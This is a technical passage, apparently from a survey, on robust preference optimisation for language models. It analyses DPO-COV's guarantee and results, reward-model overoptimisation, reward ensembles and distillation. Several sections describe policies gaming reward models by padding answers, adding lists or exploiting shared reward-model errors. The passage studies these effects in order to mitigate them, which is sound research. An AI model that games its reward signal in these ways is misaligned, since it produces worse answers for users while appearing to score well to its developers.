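### What the three constants control

Setting $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=\omega=0$ gives ordinary DPO. Changing only one of these values gives R3M ($\lambda<1$), DPO+SFT ($\eta>0$) or length-regularised DPO ($\omega>0$).

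Let $m'=m+\omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ be the margin adjusted for length. Up to a common factor of $\beta$, each gradient step on the combined loss lowers the loser's log-probability with weight $\min\{\sigma(-m'),\lambda\}$ and raises the winner's with the same weight plus $\eta$.

Suppose the winner in the running example is 100 tokens longer than the loser, with $\lambda=0.7$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\omega=0.01$. The adjusted margin is 2 instead of 1. The loser's weight falls from 0.269 to 0.119, and the winner's is 0.169. If the label is reversed, the adjusted margin is −2 and the loser's weight would be 0.881, but the cap cuts it to 0.7. The reversed label pushes its loser down almost six times as hard as the correct label does, compared with 2.7 times under DPO. The length penalty weakens the correct label's effect because the better response is longer.

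### The guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward, minus $\omega$ per token and minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that the class of reward functions is convex and contains the true one. For $\lambda$ between $\sigma(R)$ and 1 and a prescribed $\eta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises the DPO-COV objective satisfies, with probability at least $1-p$,

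$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;(G^2+1)(3+e^R)\sqrt{\frac{K+5\log(|\mathcal N|/p)}{n}}.$$

$G$ is a single-policy coverage coefficient like the one in the bound for DPO+SFT. $|\mathcal N|$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class to within $1/n$. $K$ is the total corruption, the sum of the absolute values of the true noise terms. If $K$ stays of order $\log n$, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a log factor.

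Apart from its noise terms, this bound improves on the one Liu and colleagues give for DPO+SFT by replacing a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$ with $3+e^R$. For rewards between 0 and 3, this lowers the factor from 445 to 23. The number of pairs required scales with the square of the factor, so this change alone reduces it by a factor of about 370. The gain comes from a tighter estimate of how flat the logistic function gets at large reward gaps.

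The guarantee is less informative about length bias. Because $J$ already includes the length penalty $\omega$, the theorem guarantees only that the policy comes close to the best one for the chosen $\omega$. This holds even if $\omega=0$, or if $\omega$ is so large that the best policy gives one-word answers. The developer still has to choose a value that removes the bias without removing useful content.

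Convexity is also as much of a problem here as for DPO+SFT. Chen and colleagues point out that any family of policies, including neural networks, induces a class of reward functions that fits their framework. But that class need not be convex, so the theorem doesn't follow.

### How much corruption fits under the bound

In this model, a flipped label is a noise term that reverses the reward gap. Reversing a true gap of 1 takes a noise term of size 2. With 7,000 pairs, $\log n$ is about 8.9, so a total corruption of $\log n$ allows about four such flips.

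Flipping 25% of the labels in such a dataset reverses 1,750 pairs and gives $K=3{,}500$. Treating the flips as a lower chance that each label is correct gives a similar total of about 3,700, because the chance of a label favouring the better response drops from 73.1% to 61.6%, which corresponds to a noise term of 0.53 on each pair. Either way, $K$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound stops shrinking.

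With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap in $J$ can't exceed 2. For a very small reward class, with $\log(|\mathcal N|/p)=10$, and 7,000 clean pairs, the bound is $0.48\,(G^2+1)$, which can be informative if coverage is good. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the bound is $4.1\,(G^2+1)$, which is always above 2 and therefore uninformative.

The condition is still weaker than the one Chen and colleagues attribute to Bukharin and colleagues' analysis of R3M, where the number of corrupted labels stays constant as the dataset grows. Chen and colleagues' bound also covers the learned policy, whereas the R3M bound covers only the reward and noise estimates. Their bound still shrinks, though more slowly, whenever corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. If $K$ grows like $\sqrt n$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$. But human annotators ordinarily have a constant error rate, and in that case the bound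 doesn't guarantee convergence.

The prescribed $\eta$ depends on $K$ too:

$$\eta=\frac{2\sqrt{K+5\log(|\mathcal N|/p)}}{\sqrt n\,(3+e^R)}.$$

In the same example it is 0.03 for clean labels and 0.25 with 25% flips. A developer who doesn't know the error rate can't compute it. It is also awkward that more corruption calls for a larger $\eta$, because a larger $\eta$ strengthens imitation of the recorded winners when more of them are the worse response. This is harmless in the theorem, because the baseline only has to be well covered, not good. It may be harmful in a real training run that ends before the optimum.

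### The noise term drops out of the theorem

The theorem requires $\lambda\ge\sigma(R)$, and this has a consequence that Chen and colleagues don't draw. If $\lambda$ is at least $\sigma(R)$, then $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ is at most $-R$. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so no reward function in the class can give a pair a gap below $-R$. One of the paper's own lemmas states the same limit for the implicit rewards of every policy in the class, once they include the length term. The noise formula therefore gives

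$$\delta_i\le\max\{0,\,-R+R\}=0$$

for every pair and every policy that the theorem considers.

Under the theorem's conditions, DPO-COV is DPO+SFT with a length penalty, and the noise term has no effect. The same bound holds with $\lambda=1$. The bound shows that pessimistic DPO tolerates a small total amount of corruption without any correction, but it is not evidence that R3M's noise terms help.

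The proof suggests why the condition is there. Each unit of estimated noise can improve the fit to the labels by at most $\sigma(R)$, and the penalty must be at least that large to cancel the improvement. A smaller $\lambda$ leaves a remainder that the proof doesn't bound, but the noise term has an effect only when $\lambda$ is smaller than $\sigma(R)$. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.7 and 0.1. The theorem covers 0.7 only if rewards span less than 0.85, and it never covers 0.1, because $\sigma(R)$ is at least one half.

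A tighter proof would not fix the bound's failure under a constant error rate, because the learned gap itself is wrong. If the noise term is zero and 25% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 leads to a learned gap of about 0.47 even with unlimited data, as in ordinary DPO.

### Why the sign changes online

The online version of DPO-COV collects new labels during training. Its loss replaces the supervised term with $+\beta\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$, where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from the reference policy. The online loss therefore lowers the probability of familiar responses, which the offline loss raises.

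The reason is that an online learner can check its guesses. In the earlier example, annotators compared A with B and never saw C. An offline learner cannot find out whether C is good, so it is prudent to avoid it. Online, a policy that moves some probability to C will soon generate it, and a judge will compare it with a response from the reference policy. If C is gibberish, it loses, and the ordinary DPO part of the loss lowers its probability. If C is excellent, the policy has found a response that pessimism would have ruled out. Theorists call this rule *optimism*, and it has long been the standard counterpart to pessimism when a learner can gather its own data.

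After $T$ rounds with one new pair each, a policy drawn at random from the rounds has an expected gap in $J$ of at most

$$37\,(3+e^R)\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{G_{\text{on}}}{T}\Big[\log\frac{4T|\mathcal N|}{p}+K\Big]}.$$

The coefficient $G_{\text{on}}$ measures how well a single policy can cover the responses of all the others. This theorem drops two of the least realistic offline assumptions, a convex reward class and good coverage in existing data. But its constants are so large that, in the small example with rewards between 0 and 1, clean labels and the most favourable coverage possible, the bound drops below 2 only after more than 100 million rounds.

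The noise term is zero here too, because $\lambda$ has the same range. $K$, now summed over all rounds, must again stay small. A judge with a constant error rate breaks that condition, and an optimistic policy will keep finding responses that the judge has not yet labelled and may mislabel.

### Results on AlpacaEval

Chen and colleagues trained a Gemma-based model with seven billion parameters on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. They fixed $\beta$ at 0.05 and chose the other constants by grid search on held-out pairs. In a second test, they flipped 25% of the labels at random. The online runs used three rounds, with another language model as the judge and half of the original dataset mixed in. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against a version of GPT-4.

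| Loss | Original labels | 25% flipped | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 6.50% | 7.87% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| Noise term only | 7.04% | 6.80% | 7.03% |
| DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% | 6.58% |
| Pessimism only (online: optimism only) | 5.50% | 5.92% | 6.23% |
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% | 4.92% |

DPO-COV comes first in two of the three columns. It leads DPO on the original labels by 1.3 percentage points and the length penalty alone by 0.3 points, or two or three of the 805 prompts. With that many prompts and a win rate near 7%, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.9 points, so the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 1.3 points if their errors were independent. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this somewhat, but variation between training runs adds to it, and Chen and colleagues report no error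 bars.

The results with flipped labels give the least support to the combined method, DPO-COV. The noise term alone did better than all three corrections together, and flipping labels lowered DPO-COV's score by 1.1 points, the largest drop of any method, compared with 0.3 for DPO. With pessimism alone, the score rose by 0.4 points after the flips. Most of these changes are probably due to chance.

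The pessimistic term on its own never beat DPO, offline or online. Liu and colleagues trained the same series of Gemma models on the same dataset and report that DPO+SFT improves on DPO, although the length-controlled difference was only 0.1 points. Their DPO baseline reached 15.4%, more than twice the 6.29% that Chen and colleagues measured. This may be because Chen and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate, so their models may not have learnt much.

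### Did the faults occur at all?

Response lengths support the same conclusion. DPO was expected to make answers longer, but in this experiment it made them about 5% shorter than the starting model's, so there was no growth in length for a penalty to correct. The length penalty alone made answers less than 0.5% shorter than DPO's, and the shortest answers came from the noise term, which isn't meant to affect length. After training on flipped labels, every model's answers were within 1% of the starting length.

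The experiment doesn't show overoptimisation either. Showing it would require a curve of quality against training time or KL divergence, but the comparison includes only final models, trained for two passes at a low learning rate. Of the three faults, only label errors were certainly present, and getting a quarter of the labels wrong lowered DPO's score by 0.3 points.

Chen and colleagues also used maths and science questions to test the models trained on the original labels. DPO-COV had the highest score on four of five sets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved 46.8%, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 42.4% for the starting model. On the harder set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, it scored 49.3% and DPO scored 46.5%. On the main set of GPQA, which has graduate-level questions with four options, DPO-COV beat DPO by 3.8 points, and DPO also scored below the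 starting model. But on the "diamond" set, a selection of 198 questions from the main one, DPO-COV scored 3.5 points lower than DPO, a difference of seven questions.

Chen and colleagues object that earlier methods for handling more than one fault need several reward models, but they run neither such an ensemble nor RLHF-COV itself for comparison. There also seem to be no independent replications.

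### Settings that leave a term idle

The constants in the best offline run are small. With $\omega=0.0005$, a 100-token difference in length shifts the margin by 0.05 and changes a pair's weight at the start of training from 0.500 to 0.488. Shifting the margin by 1 would take a difference of 2,000 tokens. Park and colleagues' penalty of 0.01 is 20 times as large. The effect would be larger with unlimited training, where at $\beta=0.05$ a shift of 0.05 makes the longer response 2.7 times less probable relative to the shorter one, but these runs were short. The supervised term, with $\eta=0.0005$, adds a thousandth to the winner's initial weight. The run with pessimism alone used a value of $\eta$ ten times as large.

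The paper gives contradictory values for the remaining parameter, $\lambda$. For the same win rates on the original labels, the main text gives $\lambda=0.7$ for DPO-COV and 0.1 for the noise term alone, while the appendix swaps the two values.

If 0.7 is right, the cap applies only when the adjusted margin is below −0.85. To reach that at $\beta=0.05$, the policy would have to shift its odds against the recorded winner by a factor of about 20 million, which probably happened for few pairs. In that case, DPO-COV was almost the same loss as the length penalty alone, and the 0.3-point difference between them mainly reflects run-to-run variation.

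If 0.1 is the correct value, it was the length penalty that had no effect. Every pair with an adjusted margin below 2.2 gets a weight of exactly 0.1, whichever response is longer. At the start of training, only a length difference of more than 4,000 tokens could give a pair a different weight.

### Corrections that get in each other's way

The second case is an example of a general conflict between length penalties and caps. A length penalty works by giving pairs with a shorter winner more weight than pairs with a longer one, but a cap removes large weights. The table shows this conflict at the start of training for a 100-token difference and a stronger penalty, $\omega=0.01$.

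| Cap | Weight, winner longer | Weight, winner shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| $\lambda=0.7$ | 0.269 | 0.700 |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The noise term treats a concise preferred response as a likely labelling error because its length-adjusted margin is low. A strict cap removes the length correction until margins have grown. Computing the noise term from the unadjusted margin would avoid this misclassification, but the loss would no longer follow from the joint objective.

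Wrong labels also affect the policy through the supervised term. The cap limits a suspicious pair's influence through the comparison, but $\eta$ stays the same however implausible the label is. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the value of 0.25 that the theorem gave in the example with 25% flips, imitation pulls the policy towards a mislabelled winner more than twice as strongly as the comparison does. Liu and colleagues allow the baseline responses to come from the initial model instead of the recorded winners. This avoids label errors in the supervised term, but the policy no longer imitates the responses that people preferred.

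The supervised term could make answers longer or shorter. It sums log-probabilities over tokens with no length penalty, so long preferred answers contribute more to it. But DPO-trained models in Park and colleagues' experiments wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, so imitating the data should shorten them. Park and colleagues' length penalty also kept the policy closer to its starting point, so correcting for length may also help limit overoptimisation.

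Correcting for random label errors can give more influence to an adversary who changes labels deliberately. rDPO in effect rescales the labels to correct for random flips, so if the adversary changes one recorded label after those flips, its rescaled value moves by 1.67 instead of 1 at a flip rate of 20%, and by 5 at a rate of 40%. If the adversary acts before the random flips, the average effect stays at 1. Zhou and colleagues analyse both orders for log-linear policies and find that corruption after the random flips is the harder case.

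The experiments with DPO-COV can't show how strongly its three corrections interact. Chen and colleagues tested the loss with no corrections, with each one alone and with all three, but not with any pair. A gain from the full combination could therefore come from two of the corrections while the third makes results worse.

### Combining fewer corrections

A narrower combination, a variant of $\chi$PO, avoids some of these problems. It replaces the log loss with the squared error between the label and the predicted probability of that label, and has a guarantee under both label corruption and limited coverage. The squared error gives the same gradient weight as Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=1$, so a label that strongly contradicts the policy loses its influence, yet on clean data the margin still settles at the true gap. The $\chi^2$ penalty inside the margin provides the pessimism, so the loss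 needs no separate term for imitating winners, which would pull the policy towards mislabelled responses. The loss has no length penalty. Adding one inside the margin would be simple, but the squared error would again give less weight to some concise winners, because it also discounts pairs that look implausible.

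## What does an ensemble of reward models achieve, and where does it fail?

The corrections so far all change the DPO loss. A reward ensemble instead compares the scores of several reward models. A policy can earn a high score from one model by exploiting its mistakes, but the others may still give the same response a low score. This protects the policy only if the models make different mistakes, and in practice they share many.

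### How optimisation outruns a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model and trained *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Each label marked the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no errors or disagreement. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by keeping the best-scoring of $n$ responses (best-of-$n$).

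As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose, peaked and fell. For PPO, the gold score followed the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later borrowed for DPO. For best-of-$n$, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it is more than a description of finished runs.

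Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training but overoptimised about as much. A KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. If we select responses with high proxy scores, then on average half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward, so the true reward still rises. It falls only if the proxy makes systematic errors outside its training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may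 learn to reward length without limit.

Averaging several reward models reduces the noise. With five models whose noise is independent, the noise variance drops to a fifth, and 83% of the gain is real instead of 50%. Averaging reduces systematic errors only if the models extrapolate differently.

### What more comparisons can buy

More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how much true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons when its KL divergence from the starting model is at most $K$. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. The average gain is then at most

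$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the ceiling. Doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 does raise it, but only by about 4% if $p$ is 1%, and by less if $p$ is larger.

The ceiling applies no matter how the learner uses the comparisons, so an ensemble trained on the same data can get closer to it but not above it. But real reward models also generalise from one response to another and use knowledge from pretraining, an advantage the theory leaves out.

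In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve fit barely better than plain $\log M$, explaining 99.2% of the variation against 99.0%. Its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

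Aouad and colleagues also replaced the noise-free labels with random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The same pattern held for the two proxies they tested, with a looser fit (95.1% for the smallest, where $\log M$ now did slightly better). The curve kept its shape despite heavy disagreement, but this doesn't show that disagreement is harmless. The changed labels also come mostly from close pairs and have no systematic bias for a policy to exploit. Every run used a single reward model, so the study doesn't show how an ensemble would change the curve.

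### Five scores for one response

The easiest way to make the members of an ensemble differ is to change the random seed, which sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Training each member on its own part of the data makes the members differ more, but each then learns from less data. Members can also start from separately pretrained networks, or share one network and differ only in small added parts.

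For a response with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the usual ways to combine them are

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble score response A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B at 4.0, 4.5, 0.5, 3.8 and 4.2.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
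|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.40 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.00 | 1.24 | A |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2.00 | 2.32 | B |

The mean selects B, and the cautious rules select A as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.65. The cautious choice isn't necessarily right, because the third member's low score for B may reflect a real flaw that the other scores don't, or it may be an error. With the minimum, a low score from any single member can rule out a response.

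The cautious rules also work only if the members share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. Adding 5 to the third member's scores for both responses changes neither its preferences nor the 1.4-point difference between the means. But the minimum is now 2.0 for A and 3.8 for B, so the choice switches to B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the centre of every member's scores towards zero.

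### Strong results with a gold reward

The most favourable evidence comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023). They repeated the gold-reward setup with open models. The gold model was a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 pairs with different seeds. They tested ensembles both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong.

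In best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models achieved a final gold score about 30% higher than the average single member with clean labels, and about 75% higher with label errors. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation with label errors, as one would expect if the policy can exploit a single member that scores a response far too high.

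PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the policy's improvement. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell.

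The members' disagreement supports the intended explanation. When 25% of the labels were wrong and PPO optimised the members' mean score, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold, so the policy was moving towards responses on which they disagreed. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Ensembles also helped when the members had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little.

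Ensembles helped most with wrong labels, even though every member learnt from the same ones. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors, unlike many human errors, had no pattern for the networks to generalise from. Each network probably fitted them differently, depending on its seed, which made the members disagree.

### Members that share a pretraining run share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences instead of a gold model's. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet for both dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed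 more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on responses that the other models considered overrated. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed, like those of Coste and colleagues, therefore underestimates its own uncertainty. For best-of-$n$ summaries with the largest reward models, the win rates against the starting policy were:

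| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so these figures may be too high. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a prompted PaLM 2 model not trained on that data, but with this judge the win rate fell in more cases as reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point.

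The cautious scoring rules mattered much less than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Cautious rules helped slightly for smaller reward models on the summary task. The results likely differ because Coste and colleagues used much smaller ensemble members and added wrong labels, both of which make individual scores noisier.

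A small calculation shows why correlated members are of limited use. If each member's error has variance $v$ and any two members' errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean has variance

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of $c = 0.5$ between members, five members reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 50%. Pretraining each member separately lowers $c$, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model several times.

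Even pretraining the reward models separately didn't remove their shared errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of such models, about half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 8% of the rejected answers in the data. The summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. On a third task, where the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers. The ensemble's members gave high scores to the same shortcuts, so their combined score didn't reveal the problem.

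Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles measure uncertainty. The members' scores tend to differ for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can be similar far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate the same trend. Optimisation pushes the policy into that region.

### When every member is wrong in the same way

Of the three faults, ensembles directly address only overoptimisation. They reduce the harm from wrong labels when the errors make the members disagree, but they don't correct the labels. When labels are flipped at random and data is unlimited, every member learns the same shrunken gap as ordinary DPO, so their mean equals their minimum and their variance is zero.

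Label errors that follow a pattern are worse for an ensemble than random ones. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a confident but wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Each member learns a reward gap of about 1.4 in favour of the wrong answer, and their agreement looks like certainty. Pan and colleagues write the training loss as a weighted sum of the loss on the correct label and the loss on the wrong one. When errors are common enough, the wrong-label term determines what the model learns, and all members minimise the same sum. In their tests with deliberately flipped labels, a loss that filters out suspicious labels beat ordinary training at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so larger models still benefited from it. Developers could train each member of an ensemble with such a loss.

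Length bias works the same way. Suppose each of the five members scores an answer by its true quality plus a bonus per token, and the learnt bonuses are 0.008, 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012. The table compares a good answer of 100 tokens with a worse, padded one of 400.

| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0 |
| Members' scores | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 3.2, 3.6, 4.0, 4.4, 4.8 |
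| Mean | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.98 | 3.68 |

Every rule favours the padded answer. Taking the minimum still rewards extra tokens at the lowest member's rate, however long the answer gets. The variance penalty grows with the square of the length, so it stops answers from getting longer, but only at 2,500 tokens. A length penalty on the ensemble's score would address the bias more directly, but choosing its strength is as hard as it is for DPO.

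### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take a lot of memory and computation, so several methods share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses one shared body with three linear *heads*, each of which outputs a score, and takes the lowest score. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models from Meta's OPT family, PPO reached similar gold scores with this method and with three full models. In both cases it avoided the late decline seen with a single model.

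Three full models may not be the strongest comparison, though. Ahmed and colleagues chose three because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from adding a fourth, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gain.

If the linear heads of an ensemble share a fixed body, fitting each head is a convex problem, so with enough training the heads agree wherever the data determine an answer. They keep their random initial differences only in directions that the data leave open. Disagreement is most useful there, but no head can respond to a flaw that the shared body doesn't represent. Training the body as well, as Ahmed and colleagues do, complicates this analysis but doesn't remove that limit.

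Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow more variety because they change the inner layers of the network as well as the final score. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each member its own adapter on a shared base model and adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters' matrices. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging specialised sub-networks into one reward model, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads did. The members still share a pretraining run, so they also share the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues traced to pretraining.

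WARM (weight averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. Scoring a response then takes no more compute than with one model. If the members' parameters are close together, the network's score is roughly the mean of their scores, which can cancel some of their individual errors. But because the network gives only one score, it can't be used to take the minimum of the members' scores or penalise their variance. Averaging parameters also works reliably only when the members start from the same pretrained model, so they can't differ in pretraining, which is the most useful source of variety.

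The tests by Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Ahmed et al. date from 2023 and 2024, and none used ensemble members with more than three billion parameters. They don't show how much the errors of today's much larger reward models differ.

### From five networks to a confidence set

The theory behind cautious scoring uses a much larger collection of reward functions. Let $L(r)$ be the total Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function on the data and $\hat r$ the function with the lowest loss. The *confidence set* contains every reward function in the chosen class that fits almost as well:

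$$\mathcal C = \{\,r : L(r) \le L(\hat r) + \zeta\,\}.$$

The slack $\zeta$ is large enough for the set to contain the true reward with high probability. The learner then looks for the policy with the best worst case,

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal C}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big],$$

where $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a fixed baseline. If the true reward is in the set, the worst case can't exceed the policy's true advantage over the baseline, so no policy can look better than it is. The game behind DPO+SFT is a softer version, in which a poor fit to the labels costs the adversary something instead of being forbidden.

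Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed this approach in 2023 for rewards that are linear in fixed features. As Aouad and colleagues recount, they proved that a policy trained on $\hat r$ alone can fail where the pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data meet a coverage condition. In the linear case, the worst value is the ordinary estimate minus a penalty proportional to

$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

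Here $v$ is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and the baseline's, and $\Sigma$ measures how much each feature varies between the paired responses in the data. If one feature differs in 10,000 pairs and another differs by the same amount in only 100, the penalty for an equal shift is ten times as large for the second feature. Zhan and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2023 to more general classes of reward functions, using likelihood-based confidence sets.

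Taking the worst case over a rich enough set of reward functions gives an untested response a very low reward, as the adversary does in the DPO+SFT game. Five trained networks are a poor substitute for such a set, because training isn't designed to find reward functions that give low rewards to untested responses. It produces networks that fit the data in similar ways, and all five may give an untested response a high score.

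An ensemble can also be too cautious, because it takes the minimum score separately for each response. Suppose one member gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that chooses A and B equally often averages 1 under either member, so its worst-case average is 1. But the minimum score for each response is 0, so the ensemble gives the policy a score of 0.

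Both methods fail when the labels are biased. The guarantee assumes that the labels follow the true reward, so a confidence set accounts only for the error from having too few of them. If judges consistently favour length, more data shrinks the set around a reward that favours length, and the true reward ends up outside it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such sets also do not account for uncertainty about the features that pretraining provides. They suggest measuring how far a response lies from the preference data. The penalty in the linear case does this, but only in terms of the network's own features, so a padded answer whose features resemble those of a thorough one would still count as close to the data.

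## Can an ensemble be used without reinforcement learning or without reward models?

Reward ensembles normally guide reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ selection. Two methods keep DPO's offline training instead. Reward-model distillation trains the policy to reproduce reward models' scores on the pairs in the dataset. PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation) needs no reward models, because its ensemble consists of policies trained with a loss close to DPO's.

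### Scores as targets

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first train a reward model $r$ on the preference pairs and use it to score both responses in each pair. They then train the policy with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - m\big)^2\Big],$$

where $m$ is the policy's margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reward model scores the two responses in the running example at 2.3 and 1.5, the target is 0.8. A policy with a margin of 1 then has a loss of 0.04, and further training lowers its margin.

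On a pair with only one label, DPO would keep raising the margin $m$, whatever the value of $\beta$. The gradient of the distillation loss is proportional to $m$ minus the target, so it changes sign when $m$ reaches the target. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target of 0.8, training stops raising the margin once the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3,000.

The recorded label no longer enters the policy's loss directly, but this partly moves the problem to the reward model, whose own loss also keeps falling as the gap grows on pairs with one label. However, a reward model is easier to regularise and to check before use. It also learns from many pairs at once, so its score for a mislabelled pair may reflect the correct labels on similar pairs.

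IPO also has a finite target, but it uses the same one for every pair, and these targets can conflict. Suppose annotators prefer B to A and C to B. With a target margin of ½ for each pair, IPO separates C from A by 1. If annotators also prefer C to A, the target of ½ for that pair reduces the separation to ⅔, even though the added preference is further evidence that C is better. Reward gaps can't conflict in this way, because the gap between A and C is always the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C.

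Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as the RLHF objective if the reward model is exactly right and the pairs include every possible combination of responses. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but its condition on the pairs can't be met in practice. When the data compare only A with B, the loss doesn't constrain how likely the policy is to produce a third response C. Since the loss needs scores but no labels, developers could generate extra responses and have the reward model score them too, although the experiments reuse the original pairs.

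### Matching one of several reward models

A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a set of them, $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The policy should have the best worst-case advantage over the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_i\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

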